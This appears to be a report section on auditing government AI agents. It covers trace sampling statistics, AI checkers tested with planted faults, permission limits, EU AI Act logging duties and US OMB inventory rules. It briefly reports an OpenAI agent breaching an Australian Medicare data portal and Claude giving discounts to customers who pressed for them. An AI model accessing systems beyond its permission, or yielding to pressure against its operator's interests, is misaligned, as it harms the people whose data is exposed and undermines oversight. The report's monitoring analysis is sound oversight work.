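If auditors find no faults in a random sample of n cases, the 95% upper bound on the fault rate is roughly 3/n. For 300 cases that is about 1%, so the auditors can't rule out that 1,000 of the year's 100,000 cases were faulty.

| Fault rate | Faulty cases in 100,000 | Chance that a sample of 300 includes one | Clean cases needed to rule out this rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1,000 | 95% | about 300 |
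| 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 26% | about 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10 | 3% | about 30,000 |

Reading 30,000 traces at 20 minutes each would take 10,000 hours, more than the 6,000 to 8,000 that Canada's audit office reported for an entire performance audit. If the auditors only needed to draw conclusions about this year's 100,000 cases, they could sample about 26,000 traces, because the sample would be a large share of the total, but that is still far too many for people to read.

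Faults in agents may also be more common than tests of a single step suggest. If an agent takes ten steps in each case and each step independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of going wrong, about 1% of cases will contain a fault. Many of those faults won't change the decision. Auditors need to decide before they start whether they are counting wrong decisions, improper steps or both, because the same 300 traces could yield very different totals.

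The arithmetic also holds only if the agent worked the same way all year. If the provider replaced the model halfway through, only about 150 of the 300 sampled cases would come from each version, and a clean result would be consistent with a fault rate of about 2% in either. With ten versions in a year, each would have about 30 sampled cases, and a clean result would be consistent with a fault rate of nearly 10% in any one version. Frequent updates therefore weaken a yearly sample even if every update is harmless, because auditors can't assume that evidence about one version applies to the next.

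Traces let auditors sample much more efficiently. Suppose the tenant's figure and the tax agency's figure disagree in 2,000 cases, and that all the faults, 100 in total, are among them. A random sample of 300 from the whole year would include about six of these cases and have a 26% chance of containing a fault. A random sample of 60 from the 2,000 would have about a 95% chance. Auditors could not identify the 2,000 cases from the decisions alone, because the disagreement doesn't appear in the letters.

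Selecting cases by suspected risk works only if the auditors suspect the right kind of case, so they also need a random sample to find faults that nobody thought of. A reasonable plan would use most of the reading time on risky groups, such as cases with conflicting records, unusually long traces or a recent change of instruction, and the rest on cases chosen at random.

### Letting software read the traces

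Some checks don't need AI, since a simple database query could find every case in which the tenant attached a document and the agent did not open it. The query would cost almost nothing to run each night, and its results would not change unless someone changed the query or the records. But a query can't determine whether a letter misstates the evidence or whether the agent ignored a relevant sentence. An agency or an audit office might use another language model to read every trace for such problems and flag the suspicious ones.

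Suppose 100 of the 100,000 traces are faulty. The checker catches 90% of the faulty traces and wrongly flags 1% of the sound ones. It will correctly flag 90 traces, miss 10 and raise 999 false alarms, so only about 8% of its 1,089 alarms will be real.

The checker is still very useful even though 92% of its alarms are false. People would need about 360 hours to read the flagged traces and would find 90 faults, whereas they would expect to find only one fault in the same number of randomly chosen traces. One employee could handle the alarms, which would come to about four each working day.

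If the agent were more accurate, a larger share of the alarms would be false. With only 10 faulty traces in 100,000, the same checker would raise about 1,010 alarms, of which nine would be real. Someone who has dismissed a hundred false alarms in a row may well dismiss the next one too quickly. Reducing the false-alarm rate matters more here than catching a few more faults. In the original example, a checker that wrongly flagged only 0.1% of sound traces would raise about 190 alarms, and nearly half would be real.

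The 10 missed faults are also difficult to study because they would be among almost 99,000 unflagged traces, and a random sample of 300 would have only a 3% chance of including one. They may have something in common, such as a language that the checker reads poorly. One group of claimants would then get almost no protection, even though the overall catch rate was still 90%.

Auditors can test the checker by planting faults. They could take 100 correct traces, put a known error in each, mix them with the others and count how many of the altered traces the checker flags. If it flags 90, its true catch rate for that kind of fault is probably between about 82% and 95%. The test only shows how well the checker catches the kinds of error that someone has already thought of.

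### Testing the AI that does the checking

In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026) asked 71 students to make a shopping assistant fail. Most had never done this kind of testing. Each student worked for 12 minutes without help and 12 minutes with AI tools that suggested tests, identified failures and drafted reports. With the tools, the average share of successful attempts rose from 4.0% to 14.2%.

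The students mostly accepted what the tools produced. They chose the same category of failure as the AI detector in 264 of the 275 turns it flagged (96%), and submitted 150 of 160 AI-drafted reports without edits. The detector might have been right in nearly all of those turns, but the study had no independent experts to check. The students also decided for themselves which attempts had succeeded, so part of the improvement could come from students counting harmless answers as failures because the detector had flagged them. Some complained that it flagged harmless answers. It flagged 89% of the turns in which it was available, and at that rate it would do little to reduce how much an auditor has to read.

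Students testing a shopping assistant for a few minutes have little at stake. Professional auditors should be more sceptical, especially if they have to defend a finding before a legislative committee. But they will also have more traces to review and less time for each. An audit office could measure how much the checker's opinion influences its auditors by having two people assess the same traces and showing the opinion to only one of them. Britain's DWP similarly hides its fraud model's scores from the officials who review advance requests.

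Park and colleagues also interviewed four people who evaluate AI systems in online retail. The interviewees wanted to know when the testing tools had last been updated, and to repeat a successful attack after a repair to see whether it still worked. One worried that a model used to audit another might have the same blind spots. Park and colleagues conclude that organisations should record the versions of their auditing tools and prompts and evaluate them periodically, as they do for the system under test.

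Suppose, for example, that the housing-benefit checker raises 1,090 alarms one year and 590 the next because an update halved its false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.5%. The city might report that its agent has become much more reliable, even though the agent has not changed. An update that made the checker miss more faults would also reduce the number of alarms, and the city could mistake that for an improvement in the agent.

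To tell these apart, the city can keep a fixed set of old traces, some with known faults, and run each new version of the checker on it before relying on that version. It should also record the checker's version with every alarm and cleared trace. If the agent and its checker both use rented models, the city has two sets of updates to track. GAO's *AI Strategy* (2026) makes continuous monitoring one of five priorities for the audit office's own AI.

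### Limits on what an agent can do

An auditor who reads traces finds faults after they happen. An agency can also restrict what the agent can do, so that an undetected fault causes less harm. For example, the housing-benefit agent needs a tenant's monthly income, so the tax agency could give it that one figure instead of the whole record. The city could let the agent draft payment changes but not make them, or let it make changes of up to €50 and send larger ones to an official.

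GAO lists unintended consequences and oversight among the challenges of agents. Some officials see tight permissions as a substitute for constant human attention. Rudolf Rojas, an IT manager at the US Department of Agriculture, considers it "untenable" to keep a person involved in every AI task after staff cuts (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). He would let agents work alone only with "minimal privileges, minimal role", a strong risk framework and continuous monitoring of the network. A US Customs and Border Protection official who spoke at the same event as Rojas still wanted people involved.

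An agent's permissions suit a periodic audit better than its behaviour does, because they change less often and auditors can test them directly. For example, an auditor can log in with the agent's account on a test system, try to make a €5,000 payment and see whether the software blocks it. The result doesn't depend on which model the agent uses, and it stays valid until someone changes the permissions. Such a change is easy to log and is a good reason for a new review.

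Auditors need to look at permissions in combination. An agent that can read tax records and another that can send messages to anyone may each seem safe. But if the first can pass text to the second, together they can send a tenant's tax details to a stranger. A rule that agents make no final decisions can also provide very little protection if officials approve every draft in nine seconds.

An agency's permissions restrict its own agents but not outsiders' agents. In June 2026, an agent belonging to OpenAI breached an Australian Medicare data portal. The government learned of this only in September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

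Making actions reversible is a further safeguard. If the city delays each benefit cut by a week, officials have time to review the alarms before a tenant loses money. For a cut of €120 a month that turns out to be correct, the delay costs the city about €28. Some actions would cost more to delay, and others can't be undone at all, such as sending personal data to the wrong address. Even if the city repays a benefit it cut by mistake, the tenant may have missed the rent in the meantime.

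Neither safeguard would have helped the tenant in the example. The agent should have raised her payment but didn't, so there was no change for a spending limit to block or a waiting period to delay. Controls on actions do little when an agent wrongly fails to act. Unless the tenant complains, someone has to examine the trace to discover that the agent didn't read the payslip.

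## The EU AI Act: duties to keep logs, monitor and reassess

An auditor can examine an agent's trace only if someone has recorded and kept it. The EU's AI Act of 2024 will require the providers and deployers of "high-risk" AI, which includes many public systems, to keep logs, monitor systems in use, report serious incidents and reassess a system after certain changes. The Act is the most developed attempt so far to put such continuous duties into law. But most of these duties do not apply yet, and the minimum period for keeping logs is shorter than the interval between yearly audits.

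### Which public systems are high-risk

Some AI is high-risk because it is part of a regulated product, such as a medical device, that needs an outside check before sale. Stand-alone software is high-risk if its intended purpose is listed in Annex III of the Act, which covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and elections.

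Much of the Act's high-risk list covers government work. The entry on essential services covers systems that public authorities use to judge whether people are eligible for benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them, so the housing-benefit agent would be high-risk. A model that picks tax returns for an ordinary audit usually would not be, because tax is not on the list and the Act's preamble excludes tax authorities' administrative work from the entry on law enforcement.

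A provider can declare that a listed system is not high-risk because, for example, it only does preparatory work. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from the regulation think tank CERRE, points out that a lot then depends on how well the provider has documented its reasons. The exemption doesn't cover systems that profile people, so a provider can't claim it for a model that scores claimants for fraud.

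General-purpose agents are harder to classify because they may have no purpose set in advance. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes draft guidelines that the European Commission published in May 2026. Under the draft, a general-purpose system would count as high-risk unless its provider clearly excluded high-risk uses in all its materials. A disclaimer in the terms of service would not be enough if those uses remained feasible and foreseeable. The law firm Arthur Cox adds that the draft covers agents whose linked actions together serve a high-risk purpose. An agency therefore shouldn't be able to escape the duties by splitting a benefit decision among several agents that each do a harmless-looking part.

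The Act also has a gap in its coverage of simpler systems. It covers only systems that infer from their inputs how to produce an output, and the preamble excludes software that only follows rules people wrote. The Australian penalties system would therefore have fallen outside the Act.

### When the duties start

The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Six days before that, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) entered into force and postponed them. The legislators explained that technical standards were late and many national authorities were not ready, which would have made compliance more expensive than planned.

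| System | The high-risk rules apply from |
|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems listed in Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 |
| Systems for public authorities that are already in service when the rules start | 2 August 2030, or earlier after a significant change of design |
| AI in the EU's large border, visa and police databases, if in service before 2 August 2027 | 31 December 2030 |

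Many of the systems that audit offices care about don't have to comply until 2030, although the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a short guide to the timetable, describes the law as taking full effect in 2028. The 2024 Act already included the 2030 deadline, but the delay lets more systems qualify for it. A welfare agency that starts using a stand-alone system in November 2027 will have about 32 months before it must comply, provided it doesn't change the design significantly.

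This gives agencies a reason to launch software before the deadline and then either leave it unchanged or describe every update as minor. Leaving it unchanged can also cause harm, as the Australian case showed.

The articles on monitoring by providers and on incident reports have formally applied since August 2026. But they cover only high-risk systems, and the rules that define those systems have been postponed, so the articles probably have little effect before December 2027.

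### Logs, and who has to keep them

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. According to the European Commission's *Article 12*, the logs must help identify risks and substantial modifications, and help the provider monitor the system after sale and the deployer monitor it in use.

Article 12 specifies what logs must contain only for remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition in a public square. Those logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, what input produced a match and who verified the result. The provider of a benefits agent has to work out how much logging is enough. But a log can hardly help anyone identify a substantial modification unless it shows which version of the model was running, so there is a good argument that Article 12 already requires something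 close to Facchini's proposal to store the model's identity with each response.

Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs under their control, and Article 26 requires the same of deployers. They must keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless another law provides otherwise. If a city buys an agent from a software firm, and the firm rents its language model from a third company, that company may hold records that neither the city nor the firm controls, so neither article would cover them. The Act requires the firm and the model company to have a written agreement on information and technical access, which the firm could use to secure those records.

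Article 26(6) of the AI Act requires all deployers, including public authorities, to keep logs for at least six months, with a separate rule only for financial institutions. Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, which reproduces the consolidated text as amended in July 2026, and the European Commission's *Article 26* have the same wording. National law on archives may require a public body to keep its logs for longer. Some websites wrongly say that the Act itself sets a longer minimum for public authorities. Agent Liability EU, for example, gives one year for deployers that exercise public authority and for EU institutions, and cites Article 26(5), which is about monitoring.

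### Monitoring and incident reports

A deployer must assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority for it, and must monitor the system according to the provider's instructions. If it has reason to think that using the system as instructed may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend the system and tell both the provider and the market surveillance authority, the national regulator that enforces the Act.

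The duty to suspend addresses the response lag. DEWR kept cancelling Australians' payments for almost ten months after lawyers raised a problem, while it waited for fuller advice. A deployer would find such a delay hard to justify under Article 26, because the duty applies as soon as there is reason to suspect a risk, even before a final legal opinion.

The duty to monitor is weaker, because it depends on the provider's instructions. If those mention only response times and failed connections, an agency could monitor only those and argue that it complies. Governments in the European parallel audit were already more likely to measure productivity or savings than accuracy.

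Public bodies have two further duties that would help an auditor. They must register their high-risk systems in an EU database, and they may not use one that its provider has failed to register. Before first using most high-risk systems, they must also assess the effects on fundamental rights, including who is likely to be harmed and how people can complain. An agency must update this assessment if it considers any part outdated. For example, an agency that had used a score only to sort files would have to update its assessment if it began using the score to suspend payments automatically, even if the model stayed the same.

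Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life and to check whether the system still meets the legal requirements. The provider must write a plan for this monitoring. The original Act required the Commission to impose a standard template for the plans, but the European Parliament and Council replaced it with guidance and a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027. This gives providers more flexibility but will make the plans harder for auditors to compare. Providers of stand-alone systems will have only three months between the guidance and the start of the rules.

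Under Article 73, the provider must report serious incidents to the market surveillance authority. These include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights. The provider generally has 15 days to report after becoming aware of an incident, but only 10 days for a death and two for a widespread infringement or a disruption of critical infrastructure. It must also investigate, and it may not alter the system in a way that could hide the cause before it has informed the authority, which helps anyone who audits the system later.

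Many ordinary errors will never count as serious incidents under the Act. The agent's failure to read a payslip, which cost the tenant €120 a month, probably doesn't. It could well count if the agent made the same mistake mainly with tenants from one ethnic group.

Companies face a maximum fine of €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for most breaches, according to Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)*. Each member state decides to what extent its own public bodies can be fined. People affected by a high-risk system can complain to the market surveillance authority and can ask for an explanation of a decision about them.

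### What counts as a substantial modification

Before a high-risk system goes on sale or into use, its provider has to carry out a conformity assessment, which tests the system against the Act's requirements on matters such as data quality, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. A substantial modification makes that assessment out of date. Article 3 defines it as a change, after the system went on the market or into service, that meets two conditions:

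- the provider did not foresee or plan the change in the first assessment, and
- the change either affects whether the system meets the requirements or alters the purpose for which the provider assessed it.

The law then treats the result as a new system, which needs a new assessment. The European Commission's *Recital 128* gives a change of operating system or software architecture as an example. Such changes can matter, since Leshin and colleagues found that merely running a model on different software altered its behaviour enough to set off an alarm. CERRE notes, however, that under the Commission's general guide to product rules, a manufacturer doesn't have to repeat tests on aspects that a modification leaves unaffected.

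Planned changes do not require a new assessment. Article 43 states this for systems that continue to learn after sale, if the provider determined the changes in advance and described them in the technical documentation (European Commission's *Article 43*). A model that staff retrain twice a year might not "continue to learn" in that sense, but the general definition of "substantial modification" excludes foreseen changes to any system.

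The FDA has a similar arrangement for medical AI in the United States. Since a 2022 change in the law, a manufacturer can submit a "predetermined change control plan" when it applies to sell a device. The plan describes the intended changes, explains how the manufacturer will test and release them, and assesses their benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application.

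The FDA reviews and approves the plan, whereas under the AI Act most providers of stand-alone systems carry out the conformity assessment themselves. Among the systems listed in Annex III, only biometric ones may need an outside assessor. The provider of a benefits system writes the plan, decides whether an update fits it and, if not, performs the new assessment, so the reassessment that a change triggers is not independent.

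### Three updates

Suppose first that a welfare agency in an EU country builds a fraud model like DWP's. The agency is both provider and deployer, and it retrains the model every six months on recent claims. If it planned for these updates in its documentation and set limits on them, a new version within those limits needs no new assessment. For example, the agency might promise not to release a version that flags any large age group at more than twice the rate of the comparison group. DWP's model, which flagged people aged 55 to 65 at 2.8 times the rate, would have failed. But the agency could also have set the limit at five times the rate without any outsider's agreement. CERRE describes the breadth of the first assessment as a strategic choice for the provider. If the agency didn't plan for updates, it is less clear whether a new version needs a new assessment, and CERRE treats routine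 retraining that slightly shifts results between groups as a borderline case. An auditor should therefore read the plan before looking at the results.

In the second case, a city has bought the housing-benefit agent from a software firm, which switches to a successor language model when the supplier retires the current one. CERRE considers a similar swap in a tool for screening job applicants and concludes that the answer depends on what the provider anticipated. A plan that merely says the firm may adopt newer models shouldn't count for much, since nobody could have assessed a successor that did not yet exist. A plan that sets the tests and the pass mark for any successor is easier to defend.

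The definition is also hard to apply here because the firm can't know whether the new model affects compliance until it has tested it. It therefore has to do part of an assessment to find out whether the law requires one. A cheap bias test like the one Facchini ran would be a sensible first step. The firm also may not know that the model has changed, if the supplier redirects requests to another model or the model's behaviour drifts under the same name. CERRE finds that the Act largely doesn't specify how companies in the supply chain should tell each other about modifications, so the firm needs a contract that requires notice of changes.

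The third update connects the city's agent to the payment system. The agent could previously only draft changes, but now it can make changes of up to €50 by itself. CERRE lists added tools among the changes that can affect compliance, and this addition alters both the damage a mistake can do and the role of the official who used to approve each draft. It is very likely a substantial modification unless somebody planned for it. Adding a tool that only looks up postcodes probably wouldn't count as one.

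If the city adds the payment tool without the firm, the city becomes the provider and takes on all the provider's duties. The firm must give the city the technical documentation, tell it about known limitations and failures, and give it access for testing. Even so, a small city may struggle to carry out a conformity assessment and will be tempted to call the new tool a change of settings.

Changing an agent's instructions can do as much harm as giving it a new tool. The fault in the housing-benefit example came from a single instruction to prefer the tax agency's figure. CERRE's list of relevant changes includes revised instructions that unlock new capabilities. This instruction added no capabilities, so the city would probably not have considered it a modification, even though it made the agent's decisions less accurate. An amendment to the benefit law would not trigger a new assessment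 either, because the definition covers only changes to the AI system.

Small updates can also add up. Ten updates that each raise the rate of wrong refusals by 3% raise it by about a third in total, and a provider might reasonably regard each one as minor. CERRE generally wants routine updates to stay outside the rule, but suggests that the EU could require a periodic check on whether a series of small changes amounts to a substantial one. It worries about the burden this would create. Technology companies have an interest in keeping routine updates outside the rule, and Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft are among the CERRE members that gave the project support or input, but a periodic check would go against that interest. An audit office could do this check well by comparing the system in use with the one in the original documents.

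### Six months of logs and a yearly audit

Suppose auditors begin examining the calendar year 2031 on 1 March 2032. If the agency deletes its logs after six months, the oldest remaining logs date from 1 September, so the auditors can examine logs for only four of the twelve months. The decision letters and payments from April will still be on file because other rules protect them, but the auditors will have no logs from which to tell that the agent never opened a tenant's payslip.

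More generally, if an agency keeps logs for R months and the auditors begin g months after the end of the year, the share of the year they can examine is

(R − g)/12

with a minimum of zero and a maximum of one.

| Logs kept for | Auditors begin at once | Two months later | Six months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 50% | 33% | 0% |
| 12 months | 100% | 83% | 50% |
| 18 months | 100% | 100% | 100% |

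Even the one-year rule that some websites have invented would not cover the whole year unless the auditors started on the first of January.

The surviving logs may not represent the missing months. If the supplier replaced the model in July, every surviving log comes from the new model, so even a perfect result for September to December is no evidence about the old one. Logs also help agencies find the people a fault has affected. The Australian fault had been running for 17 months and had affected roughly 600 people when lawyers noticed it. An agency with only six months of logs would have had none from the first 11 months, when about 400 of those people lost their payments.

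More logs will disappear during the audit unless someone stops the deletion. An audit office can use the letter announcing the audit to ask for deletion to stop, which takes almost no effort. It could also collect a sample of logs every few months instead of waiting until the end of the year.

The amended Act lets the EU's AI Office order companies to retain data. This power mainly covers systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, and it does not apply to a city that only uses one. National bodies that protect fundamental rights can obtain documents through the market surveillance authority. An audit office is not usually such a body, so it will have to rely on its existing powers under national law.

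The Act requires agencies to keep logs for a period "appropriate to the intended purpose", with a minimum of six months. An agency whose benefit decisions are audited yearly could reasonably conclude that six months is too short. But the Act doesn't mention audit cycles, so the agency could arguably justify keeping logs for only the minimum period.

### Does the Act fit agents?

Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act suits conventional AI much better than agents. They say the Act assumes that people can define a system's limits when they deploy it, that its risks stay fairly stable, and that each party in the supply chain has a clear role. An agent can take on tasks nobody planned for, using tools from several companies.

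One illustration is an experiment in which Anthropic had its model Claude run a vending machine. Claude found suppliers and managed the stock, but it lost money by selling metal cubes below cost and giving discounts to anyone who pressed for them. A later version did much better in Anthropic's own offices. At the Wall Street Journal, the same system lost more than $1,000 and gave away a games console. Running a vending machine is very different from administering welfare, but the result is a reason to be cautious about relying on an assessment that a provider carried out in its own surroundings.

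The article also questions the Act's use of accuracy as a measure. An agent that shares out scarce housing assistance has to balance several aims, so there may be no single correct answer. This objection is weaker for many benefit decisions. The tenant in the earlier example should have received €420, and an auditor can count how often an agent gets such sums wrong.

Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues question whether several of the Act's conformity assessment procedures, which are borrowed from EU product law, are suitable for AI (*Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*).

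Gardhouse and colleagues also argue that intermittent oversight doesn't give regulators the tools to supervise agents or intervene in their actions. This is partly right. The Act requires the agency and its supplier to monitor the system continuously, but it doesn't require continuous auditing, so outsiders normally learn about the system only from an incident report, a complaint or a request for documents.

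Still, an auditor in 2031 should have much better records to work from than one today. These should include a register of high-risk systems, at least some logs, a monitoring plan to compare with what the agency did, and a description of the system as its provider first assessed it. An agency that lacks these records will be breaking the law, and an auditor can report that without understanding the model.

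### Recording who had authority

A log can be complete in a technical sense and still leave out who made the decision. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs of inputs, outputs, tool calls, model versions and errors are not enough where people and AI work together. Serious failures often come from confusion about who was responsible for what. The paper proposes that logs should also record:

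- each point at which authority passes between a person and the system
- the role the system was supposed to have and the role it actually played
- the moments when someone was meant to check the work
- attempts to correct a misunderstanding
- who owned the final decision.

In the housing-benefit case, if the city describes its agent as an assistant that only drafts letters, but officials approve each draft within seconds, the agent is in practice making the decisions. An ordinary log might show only that an official clicked "approve" at 10:42. A log that recorded both the agent's declared role and its actual role would show the difference and help decide whom to hold responsible.

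The paper's evidence is limited to an invented hiring process and one real dispute, over wrong advice that Air Canada's chatbot gave a passenger. Neither shows how much the extra records would cost or how many faults they would expose. Some of the fields also require somebody to judge what role the agent "actually" played, and the agency may prefer a flattering answer. It would be more practical to log facts, such as who could change the draft, how long they had it open and whether they changed anything, and leave the judgement to the auditor.

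An official standard could specify which fields a log needs. Under the Act, a provider that follows an official European standard can presume it complies with the requirements the standard covers. The main candidate for logging is ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard still in draft in 2025. Until it is final, an agency that buys an agent should write the fields it wants into the contract, since adding them to a finished system is likely to cost more.

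### The case against keeping everything longer

There are good objections to keeping every log for 18 months or more, the obvious remedy for short retention. A benefits agent's traces can contain incomes, medical letters and family disputes, and the longer an agency keeps them, the more people a leak will harm. EU data protection law also forbids keeping personal data for longer than its purpose requires, and Article 26 makes the six-month minimum subject to that law. A legislature could answer the legal objection by naming independent audit as a purpose and setting a retention period for it, but this would not remove the risk of a leak.

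Storing traces for longer adds little cost. Suppose the agent handles 100,000 cases a year, each trace is one megabyte, and storage costs two cents per gigabyte a month. Keeping traces for 18 months instead of six means storing an extra 100 gigabytes, for about $2 a month. Securing the data, controlling who sees it and answering people's requests for their own records would cost far more, though most of that work would be needed for six months of logs too.

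Instead of keeping every trace for 18 months, an agency could keep 25 drawn at random each month. A yearly auditor would then have 300 traces spread over the whole year. If none of them had a fault, the auditor could be fairly confident that the fault rate for the year was below about 1%. The agency would be holding 0.3% of the traces for longer than the minimum. The audit office should control the random draw, so that nobody at the agency can replace an embarrassing case.

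The agency can't identify everyone affected by a fault from a sample. To do that, it could keep a short index of every case, recording the date, model version, files opened, tools called and whether an official changed the draft, but not the contents of any document. The city could then list every tenant whose payslip the agent never opened, using the index alone.

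## United States agencies: yearly inventories, monitoring duties and the staff to carry them out

Most of the EU's duties for high-risk AI start in December 2027 or later, but US federal agencies had to meet similar duties by 3 April 2026. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that directs agencies' spending and management, set the US duties for almost the whole executive branch.

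### What an agency owes

The main document is OMB's memo M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025). It requires each agency to list its uses of AI at least once a year, send the list to OMB and publish a version of it. The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies don't have to list individual uses.

Stricter rules apply to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions or actions that significantly affect people's rights, safety or access to important services. The memo presumes that AI is high-impact when agencies rely on it in this way for certain purposes, including deciding who stays eligible for benefits, detecting fraud and penalising claimants. The housing-benefit agent would almost certainly be high-impact if a US agency ran it. The Australian penalties system would not count as high-impact, because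 the memo, like the EU Act, excludes software that only follows rules people wrote.

Before launching a high-impact use, the agency must test it and assess its likely effects, including those on privacy and civil rights. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system must review the assessment, and an official must sign to accept the risk. After launch, the agency must monitor the system, train the staff who operate it and keep suitable human oversight. Where appropriate, people affected must be able to get a human review and to appeal. If a use doesn't meet these requirements, the agency must stop it.

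The monitoring duty is more specific than the EU's, which depends on the provider's instructions. A US agency must design its monitoring to detect changes after deployment in the system, its data and how the agency uses the system. An agency that only measured response times would not comply. But the memo requires the testing and human review for this monitoring only "where feasible".

The memo also requires agencies to state in the impact assessment how they will reassess the system after a "significant modification", meaning an update to the AI, or to the conditions of its use, that makes earlier evaluations or documentation misleading. Unlike the EU's rule on modifications, this definition has no exception for changes planned in advance. It also covers a new use of an unchanged model.

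An agency can avoid some or all of these duties in three ways. It can decide in writing that a use in one of the presumed categories isn't high-impact. Its chief AI officer can waive a requirement that would increase the overall risk or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The same officer can also exempt a pilot of limited scale and duration by certifying it. The agency has to publish summaries of its waivers and of its decisions that a use is not high-impact, but it makes all of these judgements about its own systems. The memo creates no rights for the public, so a claimant probably couldn't sue merely because an impact assessment was missing.

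### No replacement, and little on agents

As of July 2026, OMB listed no replacement for M-25-21. OMB's main addition is *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), which carries out an order by President Trump against "woke AI". New contracts for language models must include terms on truthfulness and ideological neutrality. Agencies must also ask vendors for documents such as a summary of the model's training, risks and test results. This memo expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

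The contract terms do little about updates. When a vendor adds AI features to a model under contract, agencies need only "consider" requiring new disclosures. The memo also acknowledges that agencies often buy models through resellers, in which case what they can learn depends on the developer's willingness to cooperate. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that OMB's guidance also doesn't fully address the major privacy risks of AI.

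No memo on OMB's July list has agents in its title, but M-25-21 covers them because its definition of AI includes fully autonomous systems. It also warns of risks when an AI application "silently declines to take an action", which resembles the housing-benefit agent's failure to raise the tenant's payment. But it sets no minimum period for keeping logs and calls for traceability only "where possible".

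In May 2026, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and its foreign partners published a guide to adopting AI agents. The IBM Center for The Business of Government's *Weekly Roundup* (2026) describes it as the first federal guidance specifically on the cybersecurity risks of agents. The guide should help agencies keep intruders out of an agent's accounts, but a secure agent can still make mistakes, such as relying on an old tax record instead of a new payslip.

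### The latest inventory

The 2025 inventory lists 3,611 uses of AI at 56 agencies, up from 1,757 in 2024, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). About half, 1,818, were in operation or being tried out (Global Government Forum, *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government*, 2026). Agencies classed 445 as high-impact, a figure the law professor Nicholas Caputo cites in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026).

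Some of the growth may come from better reporting. When FedScoop asked Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, whether better reporting or new uses explained the increase, she said, "It's probably both and also NASA." NASA's list had grown enormously. Agencies also differ widely in how many uses they report as high-impact. An audit office could start with agencies that do similar work but report very different numbers of high-impact uses.

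The inventory was already several months old when it came out. FedScoop reported that the original deadline for sending entries to OMB, 4 November 2025, fell during a government shutdown. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) set new deadlines of 22 December for sending the lists and 28 January for publishing them. OMB published the combined inventory in mid-April. Agencies can update their own lists at any time. The Environmental Protection Agency's *Artificial Intelligence Use Case Inventory* (2026) shows that the agency first released its list in February and posted a newer version in May.

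For a high-impact system in full operation, the agency has to state on the form whether it has tested the system, obtained an independent review and set up a monitoring process. Most of these questions are multiple choice, so a reader can learn that a monitoring process exists but not its results. The form also has no field for the model's version or the date it last changed, so an entry could stay the same even if the supplier replaced the model six times.

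### What a yearly list leaves out

A system can start and end between two lists. The agency must list uses in development, on trial or in operation, and it must list a use as "retired" only if that use was in the previous year's inventory. Suppose a use lasts L months, from the start of development until the agency abandons it, and L is less than 12. If it is equally likely to start at any time of year, the chance that no list includes it is

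1 − L/12

An agency that ran 30 four-month trials a year would leave an average of 20 out of each inventory without breaking any rule. Pilots can also be exempt from the duties on high-impact AI, so a short trial on real claimants could avoid both public listing and full testing. But chief AI officers have to certify exempt pilots and keep a central record of them. An auditor should ask for that record, because the inventory won't list every exempt pilot.

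An agency can also acquire AI through a software update. Suppose the supplier of its case-management software adds a button in January that summarises a claimant's file. The inventory rules cover AI inside other software, so the agency must list the button, but the entry may not appear until the following winter. Staff may also miss the button or assume it doesn't count. M-25-21's definition of an "AI system" excludes common commercial products with AI inside them, such as word processors. An auditor could compare the inventory with the release notes for the agency's main software, which usually announce such features because suppliers want customers to use them.

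### One line in the inventory, 400 kinds of decision

General-purpose assistants are even harder to list. More than 70% of staff at the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency, already use language models, through four different tools, according to *OPM to Expand AI Use Following OneGov OpenAI Agreement* (Jamison, 2026). A State Department official estimated that the department's chatbot saves each user about two hours a week, Will reports.

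OMB reasonably considers it impractical to list every use of such software separately, so its instructions name 20 common uses that an agency can report once for the whole organisation, including drafting documents, writing code and summarising long reports. High-impact uses still need their own entries.

Suppose 7,000 employees across a department's 40 offices use an AI assistant. Each office makes about ten kinds of decision, such as those on grants, licences and appeals, so the assistant may support 400 kinds of decision. If each employee makes five requests a day over 220 working days, it handles 7.7 million requests a year. If 1% of those are for summaries that an official will use in deciding someone's case, the assistant contributes to 77,000 cases a year. The inventory would list all of this as a single entry for using AI to summarise lengthy reports.

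| Office | What the assistant summarises | What the summary is for | High-impact? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press | A 90-page committee report | A briefing for the department's head | No |
| Grants | 60 applications for a health programme | Choosing which ones a panel reads in full | Probably, for applications that nobody reads |
| Appeals | A 300-page medical file | Deciding whether someone gets a benefit | Yes, if the official relies mainly on the summary |
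| Personnel | Two years of emails about an employee | Recommending whether to discipline them | Yes, if the official relies mainly on the summary |

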